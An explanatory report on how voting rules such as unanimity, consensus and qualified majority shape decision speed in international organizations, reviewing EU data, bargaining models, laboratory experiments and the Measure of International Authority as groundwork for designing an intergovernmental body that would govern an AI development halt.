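# How voting rules affect decisiveness in international organizations, and what this predicts for an AI halt body

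## Voting rules in international organizations and how decisiveness is measured

An international organization is a standing body of three or more states, with a secretariat and regular meetings of its members. The members use a voting rule to turn their national positions into one decision. Some rules let any single state block a decision, while others let a majority proceed despite objections. Political scientists have long asked whether the formal rule changes how much an organization decides and how fast. Most expect that it does, because a proposal that needs fewer supporters should pass more often and sooner.

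How voting rules affect decisiveness matters to anyone designing a new international organization, such as a halt body. A halt body would be an intergovernmental organ with authority to lift, keep or tighten an AI halt, which is an internationally agreed stop on training or developing AI systems above a set level. No halt body has a voting record to study, so any prediction about one has to be based on organizations with other purposes.

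Decisiveness here means how readily an organization reaches decisions, whether or not they are good ones. Polat points out in *Constitutions of international organisations* that limits on debate speed up decision-making at some risk to its quality.

### The rules

Under unanimity, every member must agree to a decision or at least not vote against it. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the 27 member states meet, uses this rule for matters that governments consider sensitive. The Council's *How does the Council vote?* lists foreign policy, enlargement, the long-term budget and the harmonization of indirect taxes among them. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (EUR-Lex, 2016) says that abstentions do not block a decision, so a government that dislikes a proposal but does not want to block it can abstain.

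Under consensus, a proposal passes without a vote if no member formally objects. NATO takes all its decisions this way (NATO, *The consultation process and Article 4*). Its founding treaty doesn't mention the procedure, and *NATO decision-making* (2024), a memo from the Swedish defense research agency FOI, treats it as part of NATO's culture. Because nobody votes, a reluctant government can keep quiet and let a decision pass. During the Kosovo conflict, all the allies knew how uncomfortable Greece was with going to war, but it chose not to object (Congressional Research Service, 2003). Turkey did object in March 2011, and blocked NATO's operational planning for Libya in a dispute with France over who should control the campaign (Blake and Payton, *Balancing design objectives*, 2015).

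Gould (2016) argues in *What Consensus?*, a conference draft, that consensus and unanimity are different. Lawyers and political scientists often treat them as the same thing because one determined opponent can stop a decision under either. Gould cites a definition by UN lawyers under which delegations may have reservations about the substance and still let a decision through, and argues that the only constant in consensus is the absence of a formal vote. The details vary between organizations. At the International Renewable Energy Agency, a decision still counts as consensual if two members object. At the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the chair sums up a "sense of the meeting", which must have enough votes behind it to win if anyone called a vote.

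A simple majority is more than half of the votes cast. The UN General Assembly decides most questions by this rule, though the UN Charter requires two thirds for important ones. Posner's *Voting rules in international organizations* also lists international courts and commissions as simple-majority bodies. The EU Council uses a simple majority too, mainly for procedural matters, but there it means 14 of the 27 members regardless of how many vote, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

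Qualified majority voting (QMV) requires a set share of the vote above half. In the EU Council, a proposal passes if at least 55% of member states, currently 15 of 27, vote for it and those states hold at least 65% of the EU's population. The Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority* describes a further condition: at least four states must oppose a proposal to block it, so three large countries cannot do so even if they hold more than 35% of the population. An abstention counts as a vote against, whereas under unanimity it does not block a proposal. The threshold rises to 72% of states when the proposal does not come from the European Commission (the EU's executive) or the EU's foreign policy chief. About 80% of EU legislation passes under QMV.

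Under Article 29 of the Caribbean Community (CARICOM) treaty, ministerial councils need the votes of three quarters of the member states to make a decision. They need every member's vote if the issue has been classed as critically important to one state's well-being.

Weighted voting gives members unequal numbers of votes. The IMF allocates votes by a formula that depends heavily on the size of a member's economy. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), which its author calls a rough research note, says that changing members' quotas or amending the founding articles requires 85% of the votes. Any member with more than 15% can therefore block such a change alone, and only the United States has that many.

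### How common each rule is

Blake and Payton coded the voting rules of 266 organizations that states founded between 1944 and 2005. They classified 44% as using majority voting, 35% unanimity and 18% weighted voting. The remaining nine organizations specified no voting rule when they were founded.

These figures are coarse and incomplete. Blake and Payton count consensus as unanimity, so the 35% covers both. Their majority category includes every threshold from a simple majority upward, though most of the organizations in it use a simple majority. Each organization gets a single code, for the rule that its highest body first applied to ordinary business. The code therefore leaves out later reforms and the variety within a body like the EU Council, which uses three rules side by side. Blake and Payton also found no voting rule for about a fifth of the organizations that qualified, and these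 were less likely than the rest to be economic organizations or to have a major power among their founders.

Gould separates consensus from unanimity in a sample of 219 organizations. By 2012, more than 40% used consensus as their default, and unanimity was the least common rule. Consensus is the main rule in 60% of the organizations founded from 1990 to 2012, against 27% of those founded from 1945 to 1989. The samples and dates differ from Blake and Payton's, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, a researcher who uses Blake and Payton's unanimity class is probably studying mostly consensus. Other researchers have replaced such classes with graded scores of pooling, the degree to which states give up their individual vetoes and accept majority decisions.

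### Measuring decisiveness

The simplest measure is the number of decisions, or the yearly growth in that number. Schulz and König (2000), in *Institutional Reform and Decision-Making Efficiency in the European Union*, report that the number of EU legislative acts rose from fewer than 300 a year in the mid-1970s to more than 500 in the mid-1980s. Growth rates work better than raw counts when organizations differ widely in size and mandate, because they compare each organization with its own past. But both measures give a small adjustment of farm policy the same weight as a major reform. This is a concern in the EU, where agriculture and external trade made up over two thirds of the proposals that Schulz and König examined.

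Researchers can instead measure decisiveness by the share of proposals that an organization adopts. Of 5,183 Commission proposals for binding EU law from 1984 to 1994, the Council had decided 3,708, or 71.5%, by the end of 1995. This measure leaves out proposals that nobody made. An official who knows that one government will veto a text has little reason to draft it, so an organization under unanimity may have a high adoption rate because its staff propose only what everyone already accepts. If it then moves to majority voting and receives bolder proposals, some of which fail, its adoption rate can drop even though it decides more than before.

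The usual measure in research on EU law-making is duration, the time from a formal proposal to its adoption. Häge (2012), in *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU*, and Bressanelli, Koop and Reh (2026), in *In the shadow of the European Council*, both use it. Häge, however, measures only until the Council's first decision, formal or informal, because the later stages mostly concern bargaining with the European Parliament. Measuring until final adoption gives longer times for the same laws.

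Duration also misses proposals that nobody made, and it doesn't capture content. A law can pass quickly because the negotiators cut everything contentious. Schulz and König use an older distinction between mechanical *lourdeur* (French for heaviness), which is slow or falling output, and substantive *lourdeur*, which is the dilution of what the laws contain. They measure only the mechanical kind because they consider substance too subjective to measure. That is reasonable for a statistical study, but it may leave out much of what a veto does. Blake and Payton associate unanimity with lowest-common-denominator outcomes as well as with gridlock, and a body could keep up its pace under unanimity by agreeing on less each time.

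### Proposals that are still pending

Every study of duration stops collecting data while some proposals are still pending, so their full duration is unknown. Statisticians call this censoring.

In a hypothetical case, an organization receives ten proposals on the same day. Two years later, seven have passed, after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 14 months, and three are still pending. Leaving out the pending proposals gives an average of 42 / 7 = 6 months, but each of those three has already taken 24 months. Even if all three passed the next day, the average for the ten would be (42 + 72) / 10 = 11.4 months, and it would rise with each further month of waiting. The median would also rise, from 5 months to 7.

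The error affects some voting rules more than others. Slow proposals are the most likely to be pending when the study period ends. If unanimity slows decisions down, dropping the pending cases removes a larger share of the unanimity proposals, particularly the slowest ones, and makes unanimity look faster than it is.

The remedy is to work with the hazard rate, the chance that a still-pending proposal passes in the next short interval. A pending proposal stays in the calculation for as long as the researcher observed it. With intervals of six months, the invented case looks like this:

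| Months since proposal | Pending at start | Adopted | Hazard rate, all ten | Hazard rate, three dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 71% |
| 7–12 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 13–18 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 100% |
| 19–24 | 3 | 0 | 0% | no cases left |

Multiplying the chances of *not* passing gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.3 as the share still pending after two years, which matches the three in ten that the researcher sees. The standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, repeats this step at each date when a proposal passes. It also handles proposals that start on different days and so stop being observed at different ages.

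Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz (2024), in *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data*, tried both approaches on 1,000 simulated patients, in a set-up that censors about 31% of cases on average. The true median time was 25. Dropping the censored patients gave 22.06, and the Kaplan–Meier estimator gave 25.09. Alligon et al. also warn that treating unfinished cases as though they had finished on the last day of observation gives too low a figure.

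The method assumes that censored cases have the same prospects as those that remain under observation, as *Survival Analysis Part I* explains for medical studies. This assumption is weak when the cases are laws. In the EU, the Council can shelve a proposal by doing nothing, and Schulz and König accept that some long-pending proposals may really be rejections, but these are hard to identify. The Council decided a 1984 proposal on exemptions from value-added tax in February 1994, after 3,626 days, and for most of that time the proposal must have looked like a rejection.

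### Chosen rules and unwritten practice

Two other problems recur in nearly all the evidence on voting rules, and better statistics do not solve them. One is that states choose the rule, so organizations under different rules also differ in other ways. In Blake and Payton's model, with other features held fixed, the probability of unanimity is about 50% for an organization with five founding members, about 25% with fifteen, and close to zero above forty. A security mandate raises the probability by 48 percentage points. Comparing unanimity organizations with majority organizations therefore also means comparing small organizations with large ones, and defense with health or the environment. Small membership probably makes agreement easier and security issues probably make it harder, but there is no reason to think the two effects cancel out.

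Other design features vary with the voting rule. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans find that clauses allowing members to leave are more common in organizations with majority or weighted voting. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025), in *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, find that the mix of democracies and autocracies among members is related to institutional design, though only in general-purpose organizations. Causation may also run in the other direction, because states that already want much the same thing risk little by giving up the veto and might have decided quickly under any rule.

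Comparing decisions within one organization removes some of these differences but not all. EU governments kept unanimity for the matters they found most sensitive, which would presumably take longer under any rule. Reforms allow comparisons before and after a rule change, but Häge, who studied the Lisbon Treaty of 2009, judged it practically impossible to isolate the effect of the voting rule. In police and criminal justice cooperation, for instance, the treaty introduced QMV and gave the European Parliament new powers at the same time.

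The other recurring problem is that members may not follow the formal rule. Payton (2010) observes that almost all international organizations have official voting rules, yet many often decide by consensus. The IMF's executive board rarely votes, and ministers in the EU Council often settle matters without outvoting anyone. One explanation is that the rule influences decisions even without a vote, because a minority that expects to lose gives way early. Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* uses its title phrase for this pressure to compromise, which members feel because they know others could call a vote. Blake and Payton think this pressure is widespread.

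Custom may also have displaced the rule, giving each member a veto whatever the treaty provides. According to Golub, this is how the European Community, the EU's forerunner, was usually thought to have worked before 1987. In both cases, the minutes show decisions but no votes. If members compromise because they could be outvoted, a treaty change from unanimity to majority should speed up decisions even if nobody ever votes, but the change may do nothing if custom preserves the veto. If some organizations that researchers code as majoritarian in fact let every member block decisions, comparisons of formal rules will tend to understate the effect of a majority rule that members actually use.

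## Bargaining models and laboratory tests of majority and unanimity rules

The spatial model of voting formalizes the expectation that a lower threshold makes decisions easier. It places policies and preferences on a line, which might represent the height of a tariff or the size of a fishing quota. Schulz and König illustrate it with a council of seven members whose preferred policies lie at positions 1 to 7. A member votes for a change only if the new policy is closer to its preferred position than the current policy is.

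### The gridlock interval

Suppose the council needs unanimity and current policy is at 4. Members 1 to 4 would vote against a move to the right because it takes policy further from them, and members 4 to 7 would vote against a move to the left for the same reason. No change can pass from any other point from 1 to 7 either, because member 1 opposes any move to the right and member 7 opposes any move to the left. Policy can change only if it starts outside that range. At 0, for instance, all seven members would gain from a move to 1. The gridlock interval, the range of existing policies that no large enough coalition can agree to change, therefore runs from 1 to 7.

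Now suppose five votes are enough. If policy is at 2.5, members 3 to 7 want to move it right, and their five votes are enough to do so. At 3, member 3 is content and only four members still want to move right. Similarly, members 1 to 5 can move any policy above 5 to the left, but at 5, member 5 is content and only four members still want to move left. Only policies from 3 to 5 are stuck, so the interval is a third as wide as under unanimity.

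The same counting works for any threshold. If *k* of *n* members must agree, the interval runs from the position of member *n* − *k* + 1 to that of member *k*:

| Votes needed | Stuck policies | Width | Width if members are 50% further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 7 | 1 to 7 | 6 | 9 |
| 6 of 7 | 2 to 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 of 7 | 3 to 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 7 | only 4 | 0 | 0 |

Wider disagreement lengthens the interval more under unanimity (by three units) than under the five-vote rule (by one), so the choice of rule matters more in a divided council. But Schulz and König add that the interval grows only if the two members at its ends move apart. If member 7 alone moves to position 20, the unanimity interval stretches to 1–20, while the five-vote interval stays at 3–5. One government with extreme views can therefore block changes to a large range of policies under unanimity, while under a majority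 rule the others can act without its consent.

Giving a veto to a body outside the council also widens the interval. Schulz and König expect the European Parliament to want more integration than any government does, which would put it at, say, position 8. If the Parliament can block a law that five of the seven governments support, policies from 3 to 8 are stuck. That interval is nearly as wide as the one under unanimity without a parliament.

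### From stuck policies to slow ones

The model doesn't include time, so to draw conclusions about speed, Schulz and König assume that decisions take longer when the interval is wider. They reason that members who want to change a policy inside the interval can still win the missing vote with a payment, a concession on another issue or a promise about a future one, but such deals take time to negotiate. They consider the assumption fairly uncontroversial and used it to derive the hypotheses that they tested on EU data.

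Häge objects that the model makes no prediction about duration. In the model, members know one another's preferences and every possible outcome, so policy changes either at once or never. Häge makes a similar complaint about coalition theory, which counts the combinations of members that could pass a proposal. In the seven-member council, 29 of the 128 possible combinations contain at least five members and only one contains all seven, but these counts don't show how long any of the 29 would take to form.

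Häge instead offers a transaction-cost account. Governments start out not knowing one another's positions, so somebody has to sound them out, assemble a coalition and draft a text that its members can accept. This takes longer when more governments have to approve. A government that cannot be outvoted also has less reason to be flexible.

The two accounts differ most on uncontroversial proposals. If every government wants a change, current policy lies outside the gridlock interval under any rule, and the spatial model gives no reason for a delay. On Häge's account, unanimity still takes longer, because somebody has to establish that all the governments agree. So if unanimity slows even these proposals, the gridlock interval cannot fully explain the delay.

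### Decision costs and the cost of losing votes

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked why a rational person would ever accept anything less than unanimity. Their answer was that agreement takes time and effort to reach. In the chapter *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they complain that earlier scholars had mostly neglected this.

Buchanan and Tullock imagine a person who must choose a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up. The person faces two kinds of cost. External costs are losses from decisions that others make against the person's interests. They are highest if any single member can decide for the whole group, and they fall to zero under unanimity. Decision costs are the time and effort members spend reaching agreement. These rise with the number of votes required and are highest under unanimity, where each member can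 withhold a vote to extract concessions. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Posner and Sykes apply the same reasoning to international organizations in a passage that Forethought quotes, though they call external costs "exploitation costs". They think this trade-off, more than great-power politics, explains why every existing voting system is unsatisfactory in some way.

The balance depends on what the body may do. If its powers are narrow, losing a vote does little harm and a low threshold is attractive. Buchanan and Tullock's argument allows for unanimity on changes to the constitution itself, and they never recommended majority rule for everything. In *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent*, Hoffer and Niederjohn (2025) let laboratory groups choose their own voting rules. The groups tended to choose less restrictive rules when decision costs were high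 and external costs were low, as Buchanan and Tullock would have predicted.

### Voting when nobody can enforce the result

Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off rests on the assumption that the losers of a vote comply. Courts and police can enforce a national parliament's decisions, but most international organizations cannot force a government to do anything. Maggi and Morelli model this problem in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003).

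In one model, states vote on a series of joint actions, each of which works only if every member takes part. A common external tariff is an example, since one lax member can undo it for the whole union. Success is worth the same to every state, but the costs differ, and each state knows only its own. Some states therefore gain from a given action and others lose. At the outset, no state knows whether it will gain or lose from future actions.

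A hypothetical case with three states shows how the model works. Each state gains 1 if the action succeeds and loses either 0.5 or 1.5 by taking part, with equal and independent chances each time. A supporter therefore gains 0.5 overall, and an opponent loses 0.5. If two states are in favor and one is against, the group gains 0.5 in total, so all three do better in the long run if they act whenever at least two want to. On average, each state gains 0.125 per decision under majority rule and 0.0625 under unanimity.

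A state that loses the vote saves 0.5 immediately by staying out, but Maggi and Morelli assume that the others then stop cooperating for good. The state therefore complies only if future cooperation is worth at least 0.5 to it. Let δ be the weight that a government gives to the next decision relative to the present one. Future cooperation is then worth 0.125 × δ / (1 − δ), which reaches 0.5 when δ is 0.8. If δ is lower, outvoted states defect and majority rule fails. Unanimity is then the best rule available, because it works at any δ by never requiring a state to act against its own interest, even though it blocks some actions that would have helped the group.

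In the model, δ reflects patience, but it's also higher when governments are stable and when the organization makes decisions often, so Maggi and Morelli expect majority rule in stable and busy organizations. Raising the threshold a little doesn't help a group whose δ is too low, because a state that loses under a three-quarters rule has just as much to gain from defecting as one that loses under a simple majority. The model therefore produces either the ideal majority threshold or unanimity, never a threshold in between.

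But the rule can differ by subject. On sensitive issues, outvoted members lose more and are more likely to defect. For intermediate values of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity for sensitive issues and majority rule for technical ones, which is roughly how the EU divides them. Compensating outvoted members makes majority rule easier to sustain, but the winners must actually pay, and a member that supports a proposal may vote against it in the hope of compensation.

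In Maggi and Morelli's model, states with similar preferences are, surprisingly, more likely to choose majority rule, even though they would rarely block one another under unanimity. States that usually agree gain more from cooperating, so they have more to lose by defecting. If the chance that all three states are on the same side rises from one quarter to three quarters, the value of majority rule to each state rises from 0.125 to about 0.21 per decision, and the lowest workable δ falls from 0.8 to about 0.71.

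This result is fragile because it depends on how harsh the punishment is. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge that members would be tempted to renegotiate after a defection. If they went back to unanimity, a defector would lose only the difference in payoff between the two rules, which shrinks as members become more alike. In the three-state case, the lowest workable δ would then *rise* with similarity, from about 0.89 to 0.96. The compliance problem itself does not depend on which punishment is assumed.

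If Maggi and Morelli are right that like-minded states favor majority rule, simple comparisons between organizations exaggerate how much the rule speeds things up.

Their states also start out identical, unlike real ones. Caro-Burnett, in *Optimal voting rules for international organizations*, extends this kind of model to unequal members and finds that, for a wide range of δ, the best arrangement gives only some members a vote. A state on the losing side of a vote can also leave, and Daßler and colleagues interpret exit clauses as insurance for weak states against later policy changes.

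### Dividing money in the laboratory

Unanimity could delay decisions in two ways. First, it requires more members to accept a proposal, which makes agreement less likely even if nobody behaves differently. If each member accepts with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, all three members of a small group accept 73% of the time, while at least two accept 97% of the time. In a group of seven, all members accept only 48% of the time. Second, a member with a veto may hold out for more. But members might also be more accommodating under unanimity, because nobody wants to be the one who blocks the deal.

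Most experiments on this question use a game that the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn devised in 1989. A group has a sum of money to divide. One player, chosen at random, proposes a division, and everyone votes. If the proposal passes, the players get their shares. If it fails, the sum shrinks and a new round begins.

In the standard solution, the first proposal passes under either rule. Suppose three players are dividing a sum of money that shrinks by 10% each round. A player who votes no can expect a third of the remaining 90%, or 30%. Under majority rule, the proposer offers 30% to one other player and keeps 70%. Under unanimity, the proposer offers 30% to both and keeps 40%. A player offered 30% gains nothing by refusing, so the voting rule should affect who gets the money but not how long the group takes to agree.

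Miller and Vanberg, in *Decision costs in legislative bargaining*, compared majority and unanimity rules using 48 Oxford students in groups of three, half under each rule. Each group bargained over £20, which shrank by 10% after each failed round. The students played the game 15 times with changing partners. Under majority rule, 87% of first proposals passed, compared with 70% under unanimity. The statistical test treats the votes as independent, although the same students voted repeatedly, so it probably overstates the certainty of the result.

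The students also voted differently under the two rules. When an offer exactly matched the standard solution, 64% of voters rejected it under unanimity and 48% under majority rule, but rejection rates for higher offers did not differ. Miller and Vanberg think fear of exclusion explains the pattern. In the last ten games under majority rule, more than three quarters of proposals gave one player nothing, so a student who turned down a poor offer risked being offered nothing next time. Under unanimity, nearly every proposal gave each player at least 30%, so refusing was safe. The few students whose refusal led to a second round had turned down 28% on average and were then offered 32%.

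In *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, Miller and Vanberg (2014) repeated the comparison with 101 students in groups of three and seven. Groups of three bargained over £20 and groups of seven over £50, and the amount halved after each failed round. In groups of three, 88% of first proposals passed under majority rule and 74% under unanimity. In groups of seven, 75% passed under majority rule and 67% under unanimity.

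Buchanan and Tullock expected the disadvantage of unanimity to grow with group size. Here it fell from 14 points to 8, though the change was not statistically significant. Proposals failed under unanimity because a single refusal was enough to block them, not because voters bargained harder. In groups of seven, 91% of voters accepted under unanimity and only 59% under majority rule, mainly because unanimity proposals gave everyone a decent share. Even among voters offered less than an equal share, acceptance was higher under unanimity (75% against 51%). But if six voters each accept 91% of the time, independently of one another, all six accept only 57% of the time. The actual figure was 67%.

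So the holdout effect from the first experiment mostly disappeared in the second, but the arithmetic effect of needing every member's vote remained. The overall effect of unanimity is also less certain than it looks from the number of votes, because there were only two sessions for each combination of rule and group size. Once Miller and Vanberg allowed for this, the effect was significant only at the 10% level.

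Surprisingly, in groups of three under majority rule, about the same share of proposals passed whether a failed vote shrank the amount to be divided by 10% or by half.

### Unequal fallback positions

A failed proposal in these games hurts everyone equally. Governments rarely face equal losses, because some are comfortable with the status quo and others are desperate to change it. In *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values*, Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2017) built this difference into the game. They recruited 240 students in Bilbao, who divided 100 tokens worth €30 in groups of three. Each failed proposal left the 100 tokens intact but carried a one-third risk that the talks would break down, in which case every player received a fixed fallback payment. The three payments always added up to 60 tokens, so agreement was worth 40 tokens more to the group than breakdown.

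The effect of unanimity was much larger than in the Oxford experiments, particularly when the fallback payments were unequal:

| Players and pie | Fallback payments | Students | Cost of a failed proposal | First proposals passed, majority | First proposals passed, unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, £20 | none | 48 | pie shrinks by 10% | 87% | 70% |
| 3, £20 | none | 45 | pie halves | 88% | 74% |
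| 7, £50 | none | 56 | pie halves | 75% | 67% |
| 3, €30 | 20, 20, 20 | 240 | one-third risk of breakdown | 77% | 46% |
| 3, €30 | 0, 20, 40 | same 240 | one-third risk of breakdown | 78% | 30% |
| 3, €30 | 0, 0, 60 | same 240 | one-third risk of breakdown | 79% | 38% |

These figures cover only first proposals, and groups could still agree in later rounds. If a proposal passes with the same probability *p* in every round, the chance of an agreement before breakdown is *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*) × 2/3). With fallback payments of 0, 20 and 40, this chance would be 91% under majority rule and 56% under unanimity, so about 9% of talks would end in breakdown under majority rule and about 44% under unanimity.

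To explain why so many proposals failed, Miller and colleagues point out that each player gains little by agreeing under unanimity. With equal fallback payments, a player who voted no under unanimity could expect about 26 tokens, given how often groups failed to agree. An equal split gave each player 33, only about 7 more. Under majority rule, two players could take 50 each, about 22 more than either could expect after voting no. A player who rejects a fair offer out of pride or by mistake therefore loses much less under unanimity.

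The students were also very sensitive to fairness. Under unanimity, 85% of proposals for an equal split passed, but only 57% of those that gave the proposer 36 tokens and the others 32 each. Players with no fallback payment who blocked a proposal alone ended up substantially worse off on average than if they had accepted.

The voting rule also changed who had leverage. Under unanimity, the player with the largest fallback received the best offers and the highest payoff. Under majority rule, the others tended to leave that player out because winning their vote required too many tokens. In theory, a player with a fallback of 40 tokens should expect 53 under unanimity and 24 under majority rule. The students' behavior went in that direction, but under majority rule the player with the largest fallback did significantly worse than the others only when the fallbacks were 0, 0 and 60. For a body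 of states, this suggests that unanimity gives the most bargaining power to the governments that are happiest with the status quo.

Everyone in the Bilbao experiment could see the others' fallback payments. Governments usually have to guess each other's fallbacks, which gives them a reason to bluff. Piazolo and Vanberg (2025), in *Legislative bargaining with private information*, analyze a game in which each player knows only their own fallback value. Proposers have to offer more for a vote under unanimity, because a player gains from appearing to have a good alternative. Under majority rule, a player who appears to have one can be left out of the deal.

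Governments can also limit their own room to compromise, for example by publicly announcing a minimum demand. Miettinen and Vanberg (2023), in *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, model such announcements as binding only with some probability. An equilibrium in which these demands cause wasteful conflict always exists under unanimity, but never under a lower threshold. Both papers are theoretical, but they give reasons to expect delay under unanimity even from players who make no mistakes and do not care about fairness.

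A single veto may be enough to cause delay. Miller and Vanberg describe an earlier experiment by Kagel and colleagues, who gave one player in each group of three the power to block majority decisions. These groups took longer to agree, and the player with the veto received a larger share.

### Communication and the value of waiting

In the Oxford and Bilbao experiments, the students bargained through a computer without talking. Agranov and Tergiman (2018), in *Communication in Bargaining Games with Unanimity*, found that the inefficiencies of unanimity disappeared when committee members could talk to each other. Miller and Vanberg had expected that stating demands beforehand would cause even more delay under unanimity. Miller and colleagues note that the divisions also became more equal with communication. Under majority rule, communication mainly helped the proposer, because the other players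 competed for a place in the coalition.

This qualification matters because much of diplomacy is talking. However, talking carries no penalty in most experiments, while in diplomacy it takes up much of the time needed to reach a decision. *Legislative bargaining with costly communication* reports an experiment in which every second of discussion increased the risk that the game would end before anyone could make a proposal. Groups talked longer under unanimity. Communication may therefore prevent failed votes under unanimity but move the delay to the period before the vote. A study of international organizations that measures time only from late in the negotiations would miss much of this delay.

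In the standard bargaining game, delay is always wasteful because the pie, the amount to be divided, can only shrink. Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman (2024), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty*, let the size of the future pie vary at random, so waiting is sometimes worthwhile. In theory, groups under majority rule may then settle too early, because players accept a small pie now for fear of missing out on a larger one later, a fear that unanimity removes. The experiment supported this prediction, although behavior under majority rule differed considerably from the theory's exact figures. Whether a delay is excessive therefore depends on whether the decision gets better or worse with time.

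### From students to states

The main advantage of these experiments is that the players did not choose their voting rule, and the stakes and group sizes were the same under both rules. This avoids the problem that states with similar interests may prefer majority voting. The experiments also show that unanimity can cause delay even when everyone would gain from agreeing, which the gridlock interval does not explain.

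The gap between majority and unanimity rules ranged from 8 to 48 percentage points, depending on group size and what happened if talks failed. No single figure from this range would be a sensible estimate for an international organization. Many organizations also have far more than seven members, and the available results don't settle how the gap changes as groups grow.

The laboratory unanimity rule is stricter than most real ones. Every student had to vote yes or no, while a government can often abstain or stay silent and let a decision pass. The students also changed partners after every game, so they couldn't trade a concession now for a favor later, as governments regularly do. Both differences suggest that states would fail to agree less often than the students did, although diplomats may need a long time to arrange the trades.

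Other differences suggest the opposite. A student voting on how to divide money doesn't need approval from a cabinet or parliament. The proposals are simple numbers, whereas governments must also agree on wording, and often on what the problem is. In the Oxford games, a majority could at worst offer a player nothing. A majority of states can impose losses on the rest, which gives the losers more reason to resist.

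Finally, the computer paid out whatever the group had decided, so outvoted students could not refuse to comply, and the compliance problem in Maggi and Morelli's model did not arise. Among states, a majority may decide faster than a unanimous group would, but the outvoted governments may then not carry out the decision.

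## The Measure of International Authority and which organizations give up the veto

Governments choose their own voting rules, unlike students in a laboratory, and often choose different rules for different issues. So anyone comparing organizations with and without a veto needs to know which ones gave it up, on what issues and why.

The most detailed record of these choices is the Measure of International Authority (MIA). It scores 76 organizations for every year from 1950, or from their founding if later, to 2019. Its two main scores are for pooling and for delegation, which is the authority that states grant to a non-state body such as a secretariat or a court. In *International authority*, Lenz, Haftel and colleagues ask researchers to use version 4 of the dataset because a small coding error in version 2 affected some organizations' delegation scores. They report no such error in the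 pooling scores.

The MIA sample leans toward organizations with enough staff and documents to study. *Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) uses 72 organizations that met at least three of four criteria: a physical address or website, a written constitution, at least 50 permanent staff, and a decision-making body that meets every year. Blake and Payton counted 334 organizations founded between 1944 and 2005. Half of those in their data had fewer than ten founding members, and many of these small bodies are not in the MIA.

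### How the pooling score works

*From Scoring to Aggregation* (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017) explains the calculation. The coders first identify the bodies that governments control. An assembly counts if governments select most of its members, and an executive counts if at least half of its members vote as their governments instruct.

For each of these bodies, the coders look up the voting rule in six decision areas: accession of new members, suspension of members, constitutional reform, the budget, financial compliance (mainly what happens to members that do not pay) and policy making. They do this twice, once for agenda setting, meaning who can put a proposal forward, and once for the final decision. Each rule has a fixed value:

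| Who decides, and how | Value |
|---|---|
| Individual member states | 0 |
| A body of states, by unanimity or consensus | 0.33 |
| A body of states, by any supermajority, including QMV | 0.66 |
| A body of states, by simple or absolute majority | 1 |
| An automatic procedure, with no vote | 0.5 |

If several bodies help to set the agenda, the coders average their values. For the final decision, they use only the body with the least majoritarian rule, because that is where a state can most easily block a decision. In the World Intellectual Property Organization, for example, the top body can amend the constitution by simple majority, but only after two older unions within the organization have each passed the amendment by a three-quarters majority (Hooghe, Marks and colleagues, 2017, *How We Apply the Coding Scheme*).

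The coders then reduce the values if governments can escape the decision afterwards. They multiply by 1 if the decision is binding, 0.75 if members can opt out, and 0.25 if it binds nobody. A similar scale covers ratification, which is each member's domestic approval of a decision. The weight is 1 if the organization requires no ratification, 0.75 if ratification by some members binds all of them, 0.5 if a decision binds only the members that ratify it, and 0.25 if every member must ratify. The bindingness weight applies only to the budget and policy making, and the ratification weight only to accession, constitutional reform and policy making. For policy making, the coders multiply the two weights.

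In CARICOM, for example, a council of ministers prepares constitutional amendments, the heads of government adopt them by consensus, and every member must ratify them. The ratification requirement multiplies the score for each stage by 0.25. If the council uses its usual three-quarters rule, agenda setting gets 0.66 × 0.25 = 0.165 and the final decision gets 0.33 × 0.25 = 0.083. The average, 0.12, is CARICOM's pooling score for constitutional reform. Without the ratification requirement, it would be 0.50.

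An organization's overall score is the average of its six area scores. (If it has several streams of policy, up to five, the coders average those first.) A hypothetical organization might look like this:

| Decision area | Agenda setting | Final decision | Weight | Area score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accession | any member (0) | two thirds (0.66) | 1 | 0.33 |
| Suspension | any member (0) | consensus (0.33) | 1 | 0.17 |
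| Constitutional reform | any member (0) | two thirds (0.66) | 0.25, all must ratify | 0.08 |
| Budget | consensus (0.33) | two thirds (0.66) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Financial compliance | automatic (0.5) | automatic (0.5) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Policy making | consensus (0.33) | simple majority (1) | 0.75, opt-outs allowed | 0.50 |

The average is 0.35, which was also the average for real organizations in 2010.

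Suppose this organization now gives every member a veto over policy decisions. Its score for policy making falls from 0.50 to 0.25, but its overall score falls only from 0.35 to 0.30. This is a drastic change for decisiveness, since policy decisions are most of what an organization produces. The overall score changes little because policy making has the same weight as the rules for suspending a member, which an organization may never use. The separate score for policy making would therefore suit a study of output better than the overall pooling score.

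The weights also make the scores better suited to measuring how much authority states have given up than how easily a proposal passes. A body that passes non-binding resolutions by simple majority gets 1 × 0.25 = 0.25. A body that makes binding decisions by consensus gets 0.33, so it counts as pooling more, although any member can block a decision. Hooghe, Marks and colleagues (2017) warn that adding extra meanings to a concept can harm a test of theory as much as leaving out the concept's core.

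Scores from different publications by this group are not interchangeable. In their 2014 article, Hooghe and Marks give unanimity a value of 0 instead of 0.33 and count only final decisions. NATO and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) both have a pooling score of 0 on that scale.

### Where and when states gave up the veto

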